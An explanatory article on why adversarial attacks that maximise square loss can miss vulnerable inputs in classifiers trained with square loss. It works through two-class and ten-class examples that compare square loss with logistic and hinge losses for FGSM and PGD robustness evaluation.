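# Why adversarial attacks that maximise square loss fail against classifiers trained with square loss

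## Classifiers trained by squared error, and how a gradient attack works

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss on a set of labelled examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right class. A less common choice is square loss, also called squared error or mean-squared error (MSE). It treats classification as regression, where each class has a fixed target vector and the network learns to output the vector for the input's class.

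An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input to make a classifier mislabel it. Standard attacks do this by increasing the training loss. This can fail with square loss, because the loss also rises when the output moves past its target on the correct side, which leaves the label unchanged. A network can then look robust because the attack raised the loss without bringing the output closer to a wrong label.

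### Codes, distances and probabilities

A regression-style classifier needs a target vector, or code, for each class. The default is the one-hot code, which has a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere. If the classes are cat, dog and fox, a picture of a cat has the target (1, 0, 0), a dog (0, 1, 0) and a fox (0, 0, 1). The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) treats such a vector as a list of probabilities, so a picture that could equally show a dog or a fox would have the target (0, 0.5, 0.5).

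Suppose the network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the cat. The square loss is the squared distance to the cat code, 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The predicted class is the one whose code lies nearest, and since the dog code is at squared distance 1.14 and the fox code at 1.34, the prediction is cat. Expanding the square gives a shortcut. With $f(x)$ for the output and $v_k$ for the code of class $k$,

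$$\|f(x)-v_k\|^2=\|f(x)\|^2-2f(x)^\top v_k+\|v_k\|^2 .$$

The term $\|f(x)\|^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\|v_k\|^2$ if all codes have the same norm. The nearest code is therefore the one with the largest inner product with the output. For one-hot codes, this is the code for the class with the largest output coordinate.

Simplex codes are K unit vectors, one per class, separated by wider angles than the right angles between one-hot codes. Any two of them have inner product −1/(K−1). For two classes they are the labels +1 and −1. For three classes they are the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for fox. If the network outputs (0.7, 0.2), the squared distances from this output are 0.13 to cat, 1.88 to dog and 2.58 to fox.

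Simplex outputs also convert into probabilities, by a formula that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, prove in a few lines. The output that minimises expected square loss is the average of the codes, each weighted by the probability $p_k$ of its class given the input. The inner product of that average with $v_k$ is $p_k-(1-p_k)/(K-1)$, and solving for $p_k$ gives

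$$p_k=\frac{(K-1)\,f(x)^\top v_k+1}{K}.$$

For the output (0.7, 0.2), this gives 0.80 for cat, 0.22 for dog and −0.02 for fox. The three numbers always add up to 1, but individual numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

With cross-entropy, by contrast, the network outputs class scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class.

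| Training loss | Target for cat | Output | Loss | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square loss, one-hot code | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.70, read directly |
| Square loss, simplex code | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.80, by the formula above |
| Cross-entropy | none that is finite | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.77 | 0.46, by softmax |

The important difference is that cross-entropy, in the bottom row, has no target output. At an output of exactly (1, 0, 0), the one-hot square loss is zero and training can't reduce it further. Cross-entropy at the same output is still 0.55, and it keeps falling as the cat logit rises further above the others.

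### Why anyone uses square loss for this

The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) call cross-entropy the "more or less de facto standard" for training neural networks. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) tested whether this preference is justified. They took published architectures for language, speech and vision, replaced cross-entropy with square loss, and kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, adjusting little besides the learning rate. Averaged over five random starts per task, square loss did as well or better on 22 of 28 tasks.

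Many of those wins are small, and some are ties. The language model BERT, once fine-tuned, scored 94.0% with square loss against 93.9% on a film-review task, and 90.6% with either loss on a question-answering task. Among the larger gaps, square loss won by 73.2% to 69.4% on a small paraphrase dataset with an older architecture, but lost by 74.6% to 77.0% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the EfficientNet architecture. The evidence that square loss is generally no worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better.

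Hui and Belkin also needed to remove the usual final softmax, which seemed to hinder training, and to rescale the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes. On ImageNet they multiplied the true class's term by 15 and moved its target from 1 to 30.

Some theory now supports removing the softmax. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which squared error acts on softmax probabilities, and finds that the equation for learning has an extra factor of $\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p)$ compared with cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. At the start, when each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$, this factor equals $1/K$, so with 1,000 classes learning starts a thousand times slower than with cross-entropy.

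The other attraction of square loss is calibration, the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Hu and colleagues argue that square loss is inherently better suited to this. With two classes labelled ±1, and $p$ now the probability of the +1 class, the ideal output is $2p-1$, a linear function of the probability. The ideal output under cross-entropy is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which tends to ±infinity as $p$ nears 0 or 1, so a network of limited capacity cannot match it there. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, it was 0.0097 for square loss with simplex codes and 0.028 for cross-entropy. On the 100-class version, it was 0.068 and 0.094 respectively.

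That advantage depends on how the network's outputs are converted to probabilities. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with square loss, applied softmax to its outputs, and found it severely underconfident. Even a perfect one-hot output over ten classes has a softmax confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, about 0.23, so a network that is always right would still be underconfident. This happens because softmax is applied to outputs that were not trained as logits, so it doesn't contradict the results of Hu and colleagues, who used a different formula. Networks trained with a third variant, squared error on softmax probabilities (the Brier loss), were overconfident in the small-data tests of *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026).

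Only a minority of neural classifiers are trained with square loss, but it is still used elsewhere. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tabular data that fits its predictors by kernel ridge regression, which minimises a penalised squared error and has a closed-form solution. The method ranked third among more than 30 on the 200 classification datasets of a large benchmark. Theorists like square loss too, partly because it is tractable. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses square loss in its proofs and cites the comparison by Hui and Belkin as one reason.

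### One step, then many

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation that led to the standard attacks. Consider a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who raises each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive, and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon mn$. An image has thousands of pixels, so the score can change a lot even when $\epsilon$ is too small to see. The paper argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

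"Slightly" usually means that the changed input stays within the ε-ball in the maximum norm, the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, with ε equal to 8, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. The attacker is also usually assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the network's architecture and weights and being able to compute the gradient of any function of its output with respect to the input.

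The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $L$ the loss. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, this single step made a shallow softmax classifier misread 99.9% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. For logistic regression, the two-class linear model with a cross-entropy loss, the step is the most damaging one in the ball and not an approximation. Error in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

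This version is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label $t$. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas. The targeted attack replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, to reduce the loss for $t$. Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that, for this reason, people who propose attacks tend to report targeted results and those who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones.

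A single step relies on the loss being close to linear across the whole ball. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's inventors built it for speed and not for finding the best perturbation, and describes a refinement with many smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr and colleagues credit to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is the form now in general use. It starts from a random point $x_0$ in the ball $B$ around the original input and repeats

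$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i,y))\big).$$

The step size α is usually well below ε. After each step, the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ clips any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. For another norm, the attack replaces the sign of the gradient with the steepest direction under that norm. Because the start is random, an attacker can run the procedure several times from different points and keep the best result. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the untargeted version performs gradient ascent on the loss.

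### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the attack. The ideal figure would be the share for which no input in the ball is misclassified. An attack can show that an input is vulnerable by finding a misclassified neighbour, but if it fails, a better attack might still find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the ideal figure. For instance, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The ideal figure for that network is at most 82.1%, but one-step attacks cannot establish how much lower it is.

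The bound is often loose. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the reported accuracy of every one, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them with attacks designed for the purpose. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools, and much of their work went into choosing a better attack objective, the function that the attack maximises.

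By default, the $L$ in the formulas above is the loss that trained the network. Goodfellow and colleagues originally defined it as "the cost used to train the neural network", and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely known attack toolkit, describes FGSM in the same terms. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, uses the same loss for the attack and the training. In the formulation of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an inner maximisation finds the perturbation with the highest loss, and an outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Reusing the training loss is convenient because the code for it and its gradient already exists. However, the definition of an adversarial example does not mention the training loss, which the attacker uses as a proxy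 for the actual goal of a wrong label.

A stand-in objective can fail in two ways. First, it may be hard to optimise. One of the thirteen defences replaced the network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one, so that tiny changes to the input made the output jump and the gradient carried no useful information. More steps, more random starts or a gradient-free method may get around this. Second, the objective may be a bad proxy for success, so that even an optimiser certain to find the highest value in the ball may return a correctly classified input. Tramèr and colleagues call this problem "orthogonal and deeper" and list it among the lessons of five of their thirteen cases.

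They propose using a consistent objective, one whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. A slightly weaker property is enough for measuring robust accuracy. Whenever the ball contains a misclassified input, every point in the ball that maximises the objective must be misclassified. If an objective lacks this property, more computing power does not fix the problem and can make it worse, because a better optimiser finds the wrong point more reliably.

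Against a network trained with square loss, the default attack searches the ball for the input whose output is farthest from the true class's code. If the ball contains any misclassified input, is this one misclassified too?

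## A two-class example worked by hand

The input with the highest square loss in the perturbation ball can still be classified correctly, even when the ball also contains a misclassified input. A linear classifier with two classes is enough to show this.

Let the labels $y$ be +1 and −1, and let the classifier compute $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and predict the sign of the result. The running example has two input coordinates, weights $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, so that $f(x)=2x_1-x_2$. An input (0.8, 0.5) with label +1 gets the output 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Since $y^2=1$, the square loss depends on the margin alone:

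$$(f(x)-y)^2=(y f(x)-1)^2=(1-m)^2 .$$

This is a parabola with its minimum at $m=1$, where the output equals the target. The loss rises as the margin falls from 1 towards the decision boundary at $m=0$. It also rises with overshoot, when the output passes its target on the correct side and the margin exceeds 1. The loss is 1 both at $m=0$, where the classifier is undecided, and at $m=2$, where it is correct with twice the target margin.

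A gradient attack follows the slope of this parabola. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $2(f-y)\nabla f$. Substituting $f-y=y(m-1)$ and $\nabla m=y\nabla f$ turns this into

$$\nabla_x(1-m)^2=2(m-1)\,\nabla_x m .$$

The vector $\nabla_x m$ points in the direction that raises the margin. When $m<1$, the factor $2(m-1)$ is negative, so a step that raises the loss lowers the margin and moves the input towards the boundary. When $m>1$, the factor is positive, so a step that raises the loss also raises the margin and moves the input away from the boundary. The sign flips at $m=1$ in any differentiable network with one output and targets ±1, even if the network is not linear.

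At exactly $m=1$ the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A network that fits its training data perfectly has $m=1$ at every training input, so FGSM changes none of them. PGD's random start moves the input away from this point, but for a linear classifier half of those starts land above $m=1$, where PGD increases $m$ instead of reducing it.

### How far the margin can move

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of a linear classifier by $w^\top\delta$. The largest change within the ball $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le 1$. If the ball uses the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the best perturbation moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as its weight. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.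 Chan's lecture slides, *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020), derive both cases from standard inequalities.

The reachable margins therefore fill the interval from $m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The ball contains a misclassified input exactly when the lower end is below zero. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, state this condition for weights of Euclidean length 1: an attack can succeed if and only if the margin is no larger than the budget. (They count an output of exactly zero as an error.)

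Over that interval, the parabola is highest at whichever end lies farther from 1. The lower end is at distance $|1-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*|$ from 1 and the upper end at distance $|m-1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*|$. The larger of the two is always $|1-m|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\big(|1-m|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for ordinary regression, with $|f-y|$ in place of $|1-m|$, and builds a theory of training on it. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends it to an adversary who has one budget for the whole dataset and can divide it unevenly among the inputs. For classification, the absolute value is a problem because two inputs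 at the same distance from the target get the same maximum loss, whichever side of the target they are on.

### Margins of 1.1 and 0.9

The input (0.8, 0.5) from before has margin 1.1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the attacker can move the margin by up to 1.5 in either direction.

The gradient of the loss is 2 × 0.1 × (2, −1) = (0.4, −0.2). FGSM raises the first coordinate by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5 to reach (1.3, 0), where the output is 2.6 and the loss is 1.6² = 2.56. The opposite step leads to (0.3, 1.0), where the output is −0.4 and the loss is 1.4² = 1.96. This second input is misclassified, as the attacker wants, but its loss is lower than at (1.3, 0). The closed form gives (0.1 + 1.5)² = 2.56, which confirms that no point in the ball has a higher loss than (1.3, 0).

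An attacker who maximises square loss perfectly therefore reports that the attack failed, even though a smaller change would have been enough. The smallest change per coordinate that brings the input to the boundary is the margin divided by the sum of absolute weights, 1.1/3, or about 0.37. The attack also makes the classifier more confident in the correct class. With two classes, the probability formula for simplex codes becomes $(m+1)/2$, which gives 1.05 for the original input and 1.80 for the attacked one. Hu and colleagues explain that the default attack suits square-loss classifiers badly because the image can stay in its class with higher confidence.

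Moving the input slightly, to (0.7, 0.5), gives a margin of 0.9. The gradient is now (−0.4, 0.2), the negative of the previous one. FGSM moves the input to (0.2, 1.0), where the output is −0.6 and the loss is 2.56. The label is wrong, so the attack works. Moving the other way would give a margin of 2.4 and a loss of 1.96.

Both runs end with a loss of 2.56, but only one ends with the correct label. Someone who monitors only the loss during an attack can't tell them apart.

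For a linear classifier, the exact maximiser of square loss misses a vulnerable input when

$$1<m<\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

When the first inequality holds, the attack moves the input the wrong way, and when the second holds, moving it the right way would have caused a misclassification. No margin satisfies both if $\varepsilon\|w\|_*\le 1$. With a budget that small, no attack can misclassify an input whose output overshoots its target, so square loss is a good attack objective. It becomes a flawed one once the budget is large enough to move an input whose output equals its target past the decision boundary.

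Maximising square loss can badly distort measured robust accuracy. Suppose five test inputs have margins 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, and the margin can again move by 1.5. Four of the five are vulnerable, so the ideal robust accuracy is 20%. Maximising square loss breaks only the first two and gives a figure of 60%. Raising ε doesn't help. If the margin could move by 100, every input would be vulnerable, but the loss for the last three would still be highest on the correct side, so the figure would stay at 60%. A robust accuracy that levels off while ε keeps growing is therefore a sign that the attack may be failing.

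### A wrong direction and a wrong maximum

For the input with margin 1.1, the gradient pointed away from the boundary, and the highest loss in the ball belonged to a correctly classified input. These two faults always occur together for a linear classifier with a full ball around the input, because the margin can move equally far in both directions, but a small change to the example produces one without the other.

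Suppose the coordinates are pixel brightnesses that must stay between 0 and 1, as in most image attacks. The point (1.3, 0) is no longer allowed, so the attack can go only as far as (1, 0) in that direction, where the margin is 2 and the loss is 1. The misclassified point (0.3, 1.0) is still allowed, and its loss of 1.96 is now the highest available, so maximising the loss would now produce a misclassification. But the gradient at the original input hasn't changed, so FGSM still follows it to (1, 0) and fails to cause a misclassification.

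Better optimisation fixes this. If PGD starts from a point drawn uniformly from the allowed inputs, there is about a 64% chance that the starting margin is below 1. From such a start, every small step lowers the margin, and the run ends at the misclassified corner. A few random starts will almost certainly include at least one such run, and keeping the result with the highest loss selects that corner.

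When the same procedure runs without the limits on brightness, about 45% of random starts have a margin below 1. Those runs also end at the misclassified input, with loss 1.96, while the others end at margin 2.6, with loss 2.56. An attacker who keeps only the result with the highest loss will discard the successful runs if any run ends at margin 2.6, and extra starts make this more likely. If the attacker instead checks the label after every run, ten starts miss the misclassified input less than 1% of the time. This works only because some runs get stuck in a local maximum. The highest loss is still at a correctly classified input, and changing that requires a different objective.

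For a nonlinear network there is no closed form, but the same comparison applies. Let $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest margins the network produces in the ball. The square loss is highest at $m_{\max}$ whenever $m_{\max}-1>1-m_{\min}$, that is, whenever the midpoint of the two margins is above 1. In the example with limited brightness the midpoint is (−0.4 + 2)/2 = 0.8, and without the limits it is 1.1. An attacker usually can't compute either extreme for a real network, so it is hard to know in advance which case applies to a given image.

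### The same numbers with other losses

Three common losses for two classes avoid the wrong maximum. Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is two-class cross-entropy with $f$ as the difference between the two logits. Hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, is the loss of support vector machines. The one-sided square, $\max(0,1-m)^2$, is square loss set to zero for margins above 1. The table gives their values for the original example, in which the margin starts at 1.1 and can move by 1.5.

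| Loss | At the start, m = 1.1 | Moving away, m = 2.6 | Moving across, m = −0.4 | First gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.01 | 2.56 | 1.96 | away from the boundary |
| Logistic | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.91 | towards the boundary |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | none |
| One-sided square | 0 | 0 | 1.96 | none |

Only square loss is higher at a margin of 2.6 than at −0.4. From a starting margin of 0.9, all four losses are highest at the misclassified end, and their gradients all point towards it.

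Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general result that explains the table. For a linear model and any convex loss (with a mild continuity condition), the maximum over the ball occurs at one of the two extreme outputs. If the loss grows with the distance between output and target, as regression losses do, the maximum is at the highest reachable output when the output starts above its target, and at the lowest when it starts below. Ordinary square loss is of this kind, even when the targets are class labels. If the loss never increases as the margin rises, as with logistic, hinge and one-sided square loss, the maximum is at the lowest reachable margin, wherever the input started.

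The argument for the second group partly extends to nonlinear networks. If a loss is higher for every negative margin than for any positive one, then the input with the highest loss in the ball is misclassified whenever the ball contains a misclassified input. All three alternatives satisfy this condition with two classes. With more classes, cross-entropy needs a more careful argument, because it guarantees misclassification only above a certain threshold.

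Hinge loss and the one-sided square have a different weakness, visible in the last column. Both are flat for margins above 1, so their gradient at the starting point is zero and FGSM has no direction to move in. Random starts fix this, because the 45% of starts with a margin below 1 lead to the misclassified input, which also has the highest loss. A simpler option is to minimise the margin itself, whose gradient is never zero for a linear classifier. Chan does this. The slides call it a "maximum loss attack", but it optimises a difference between class scores, which for two classes and a linear model reduces to $w^\top x+b$.

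### Where squared error is the right objective

This problem with squared error does not arise in regression. Suppose the correct temperature is 1 and the model predicts 1.1. An attack that pushes the prediction to 2.6 causes an error of 1.6, and one that pushes it to −0.4 causes an error of 1.4. Maximising squared error selects the first attack, which does more damage. The sign of the prediction does not determine a class, so there is no decision boundary for the attack to miss.

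*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, contrasts attacks on classifiers, which have to change the predicted class, with attacks on regression models, which have to change the predicted number as much as possible. An attack on a regression model usually counts as a success if the change exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand. In one of the study's examples, a barely visible perturbation changes a predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. The theoretical paper *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) also measures worst-case performance by the size of the error, using what it calls an adversarial $L_q$-risk.

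Even in regression, errors in opposite directions may not be equally harmful. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose a direction, such as making the car turn right. Squared error treats both directions alike, so it can't represent that choice. In classification the asymmetry is extreme, because an error on one side of the target does no harm.

### The textbook complaint about "too correct" predictions

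Statisticians and machine-learning teachers have long objected to the same half of the parabola, though for training rather than attacks. The chapter *Linear Models for Classification*, from Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, warns that sum-of-squares error penalises predictions that are "too correct", meaning far on the correct side of the boundary. Its example adds a cluster of points far from the boundary to a two-class dataset. The original boundary already classifies the new points correctly, but refitting by least squares moves it considerably. Logistic regression fitted to the same data is far less sensitive to them.

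In an example from University of Toronto lecture slides, the target is 1 and outputs above ½ count as positive. An output of 10 is right and an output of 0 is wrong, yet half the squared error is 40.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Slides from the University of California, San Diego describe how least squares shifts the boundary to reduce the excess when the target is 1 and the output is 1.5.

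Three one-dimensional inputs are enough to reproduce the effect. The least-squares line for an input of −1 with label −1 and an input of 1 with label +1 is $f(x)=x$, which puts the decision boundary at 0. We then add a third input at 10 with label +1. The existing line classifies it correctly, with an output of 10, but its squared error is 81. Refitting gives approximately $f(x)=0.126x-0.087$, which lowers the output for the new input to 1.17 and moves the boundary to 0.69. The output for the input at 1 falls from 1 to 0.04. The refitted line still classifies all three inputs correctly, but the change needed to flip the classification of the input at 1 has shrunk from 1 to 0.31.

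## Many classes: how the loss can grow while the label stays

With two classes, the output is a single number, so an attack can only move it towards the decision boundary or away from it. The output for K classes is a vector, which can move away from its target in many more ways without changing the label. The running example has ten classes with simplex codes $v_1,\dots,v_{10}$, any two of which have inner product −1/9, and the true class is $y$.

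### Where the probability formula comes from

If an input belongs to class $k$ with probability $p_k$, an output $f$ has expected square loss $\sum_k p_k\|f-v_k\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to $f$ is $2(f-\sum_k p_kv_k)$, so the best output is the weighted average $f^*=\sum_k p_kv_k$. *Multiclass Learning with Simplex Coding* (Mroueh, Poggio and colleagues, 2012) builds a theory of classification on these codes and gives the same minimiser.

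Taking the inner product of $f^*$ with each code and solving for the probabilities gives the formula that Hu and colleagues prove for simplex codes:

$$p_k=\frac{(K-1)\,f^{*\top}v_k+1}{K}.$$

The derivation assumes the ideal output, but users apply the formula to the network's actual output $f$. The results still add up to 1. The squared length of the sum of the codes is $K-K(K-1)/(K-1)=0$, so the codes add up to zero, and so do the inner products $f^\top v_k$ for every $f$. But a class's "probability" is negative when $f^\top v_k$ is below $-1/(K-1)$ and above 1 when $f^\top v_k$ exceeds 1.

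### Twice the target

At $f=v_y$, the inner product is 1 with the true code and −1/9 with each of the others. The formula gives a confidence of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Doubling the output to $2v_y$ doubles the inner products to 2 and −2/9, and the confidences become

$$\frac{9\cdot 2+1}{10}=1.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9\cdot(-2/9)+1}{10}=-0.1 .$$

The ten numbers still add up to 1 and the label is unchanged, but the square loss has risen from 0 to $\|2v_y-v_y\|^2=1$. Hu and colleagues use this example to explain why the default attack fails. For any K, the confidences at $2v_y$ are $2-1/K$ for the true class and $-1/K$ for each other class.

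A loss of 1 is more than the attacker needs for a wrong label. The boundary between $y$ and another class $j$ consists of the outputs equally far from $v_y$ and $v_j$, and its nearest point to $v_y$ is the midpoint between the two codes. Since $\|v_y-v_j\|^2=2+\frac{2}{K-1}=\frac{2K}{K-1}$, and halving a distance divides its square by four, the loss at the midpoint is

$$\frac{K}{2(K-1)} .$$

This is 1 with two classes, as in the two-class example, and about 0.56 with ten. It falls towards 0.5 as K grows. The table lists several outputs for ten classes in order of loss.

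| Output | Square loss | Confidence in true class | Confidence in other classes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |
| midpoint of $v_y$ and $v_j$ | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 for $j$, 0 for the rest | tie |
| $0.1\,v_y$ | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.09 each | right |
| $2v_y$ | 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 each | right |
| $v_j$ | 2.22 | 0 | 1 for $j$, 0 for the rest | wrong |
| $4v_y$ | 9 | 3.7 | −0.3 each | right |

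Any output with a loss below 0.56 has the right label. But a loss, however high, doesn't guarantee a wrong label, because for any number $L$ the output $(1+\sqrt L)\,v_y$ has loss $L$ and the right label. Mroueh and colleagues draw the geometry for three classes. Outputs with equal square loss form a sphere around the code, and outputs with the right label form a cone. A small enough ball around the code fits inside the cone, but the cone extends to infinity, so no ball contains it. They also define two multi-class versions of hinge loss, both of which are zero at $2v_y$.

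This one-way guarantee is enough for training. If every input has a definite label, each misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.56, so the share of misclassified inputs is at most 1.8 times the average loss. An average loss of 0.01 means an error rate of at most 1.8%. For noisy labels, Mroueh and colleagues prove a weaker bound. With ten classes, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most √(1.8 × excess loss). An attacker needs the false converse, that a high loss implies an error.

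Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that worst-case loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy only if, for each label, the loss takes one value on all correct outputs and one higher value on all wrong ones. Square loss fails this test. If all the data belong to class $y$, a classifier that always outputs $2v_y$ is never wrong but has a loss of 1, while one that always outputs a point just past the nearest boundary is always wrong but has a loss of about 0.56. The theorem can't explain why square loss makes a worse attack objective than cross-entropy or hinge loss, because they fail the test too. Ranking all classifiers correctly is also a much stronger requirement than finding one wrong label in one ball, which is all an attack has to do.

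### Losses that are high with valid probabilities

Hu and colleagues trace the failure to probabilities that leave the range from 0 to 1. That is right about overshoot, and it's possible to say exactly what the range would buy. For an output that is a combination of the codes, the square loss in terms of the recovered probabilities is

$$\|f-v_y\|^2=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big[(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2\Big].$$

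If all the probabilities were valid and $p_y$ were the largest, the loss could be at most 1, reached when all classes are equally likely. Any loss above 1 would then mean a wrong label. Without the restriction to valid probabilities, this threshold no longer exists.

A loss between 0.56 and 1, though, is ambiguous even when every probability is valid. The output $0.1\,v_y$ in the table is an example. So with many classes, the default attack can fail on an input that falls short of its target. This could not happen in the linear two-class example.

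Suppose the output is $0.9\,v_y$ and the attacker can move it by up to 0.8 in any direction. The reachable output farthest from $v_y$ is $0.1\,v_y$, which has a loss of 0.81 and is still classified correctly. The boundary with class $j$ is only 0.67 away, so moving the output by 0.8 in the direction from $v_y$ to $v_j$ produces a wrong label, but the loss there is 0.77. Maximising square loss exactly therefore leads to the correctly classified output. It moves the output towards the point where all ten classes tie, even though the boundary with a single other class is closer.

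The example assumes that the attacker can move the output equally far in every direction, which is rarely true of real networks. It shows that the fault can occur without overshoot, but not how often it does.

### Directions that do not affect the label

Overshoot raises the confidence in the true class. Some changes to the output raise the loss and leave every confidence exactly as it was.

K simplex codes span only K−1 dimensions, since they add up to zero. Mroueh and colleagues give their classifier K−1 outputs, so it has no dimension to spare. Hu and colleagues use K outputs, which leaves one direction at right angles to all the codes. Write the output as $f=g+h$, where $g$ lies in the span of the codes and $h$ is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

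$$\|f-v_y\|^2=\|g-v_y\|^2+\|h\|^2 .$$

The predicted class and the probabilities depend only on the inner products $f^\top v_k$, which equal $g^\top v_k$ because $h^\top v_k=0$. So $h$ can grow without limit, and increase the loss without limit, without changing either. For example, the output $v_y+h$ with $\|h\|=2$ has a loss of 4, more than seven times the loss at the nearest boundary, but its confidence in the true class is still exactly 1.

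One-hot codes still have a harmless direction, even though they span all K dimensions and so no direction is at right angles to every code. The predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so adding the same number to every output doesn't change it. For example, with ten classes, adding 0.5 to each coordinate of a perfect one-hot output gives 1.5 for the true class and 0.5 for the other nine. The label stays the same, but every coordinate is now off by 0.5, so the loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The loss at the nearest boundary, where two outputs equal 0.5 and the rest are zero, is only 0.5. For any set of codes with equal lengths, the harmless directions are those at right angles to all the differences $v_k-v_j$, which covers both cases.

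How much an attacker can exploit these directions depends on training. With K-output simplex codes, the target for $h$ is zero for every class, so training pushes $h$ towards zero. Hu and colleagues also used weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. If the last layer is linear, the squared error and the penalty on that layer each split into one term for $h$ and one for $g$. Setting the weights that produce $h$ to zero minimises the $h$ term, and an attack on a network at that minimum could not move $h$. If training stops earlier or omits the penalty, an attack may still be able to move $h$ somewhat. Training offers no comparable protection against overshoot, because the network has to move its output along the codes to tell the classes apart.

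### The start of an attack on a perfectly fitted input

Networks trained with square loss can fit their training inputs almost exactly. Suppose $f(x)=v_y$, and let $J$ be the network's Jacobian at $x$, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. The gradient of the loss is $2J^\top(f(x)-v_y)$. This is zero, as it was for two classes at a margin of exactly 1. For a small perturbation δ, the output is approximately $v_y+J\delta$, and so

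$$\|f(x+\delta)-v_y\|^2\approx\|J\delta\|^2 .$$

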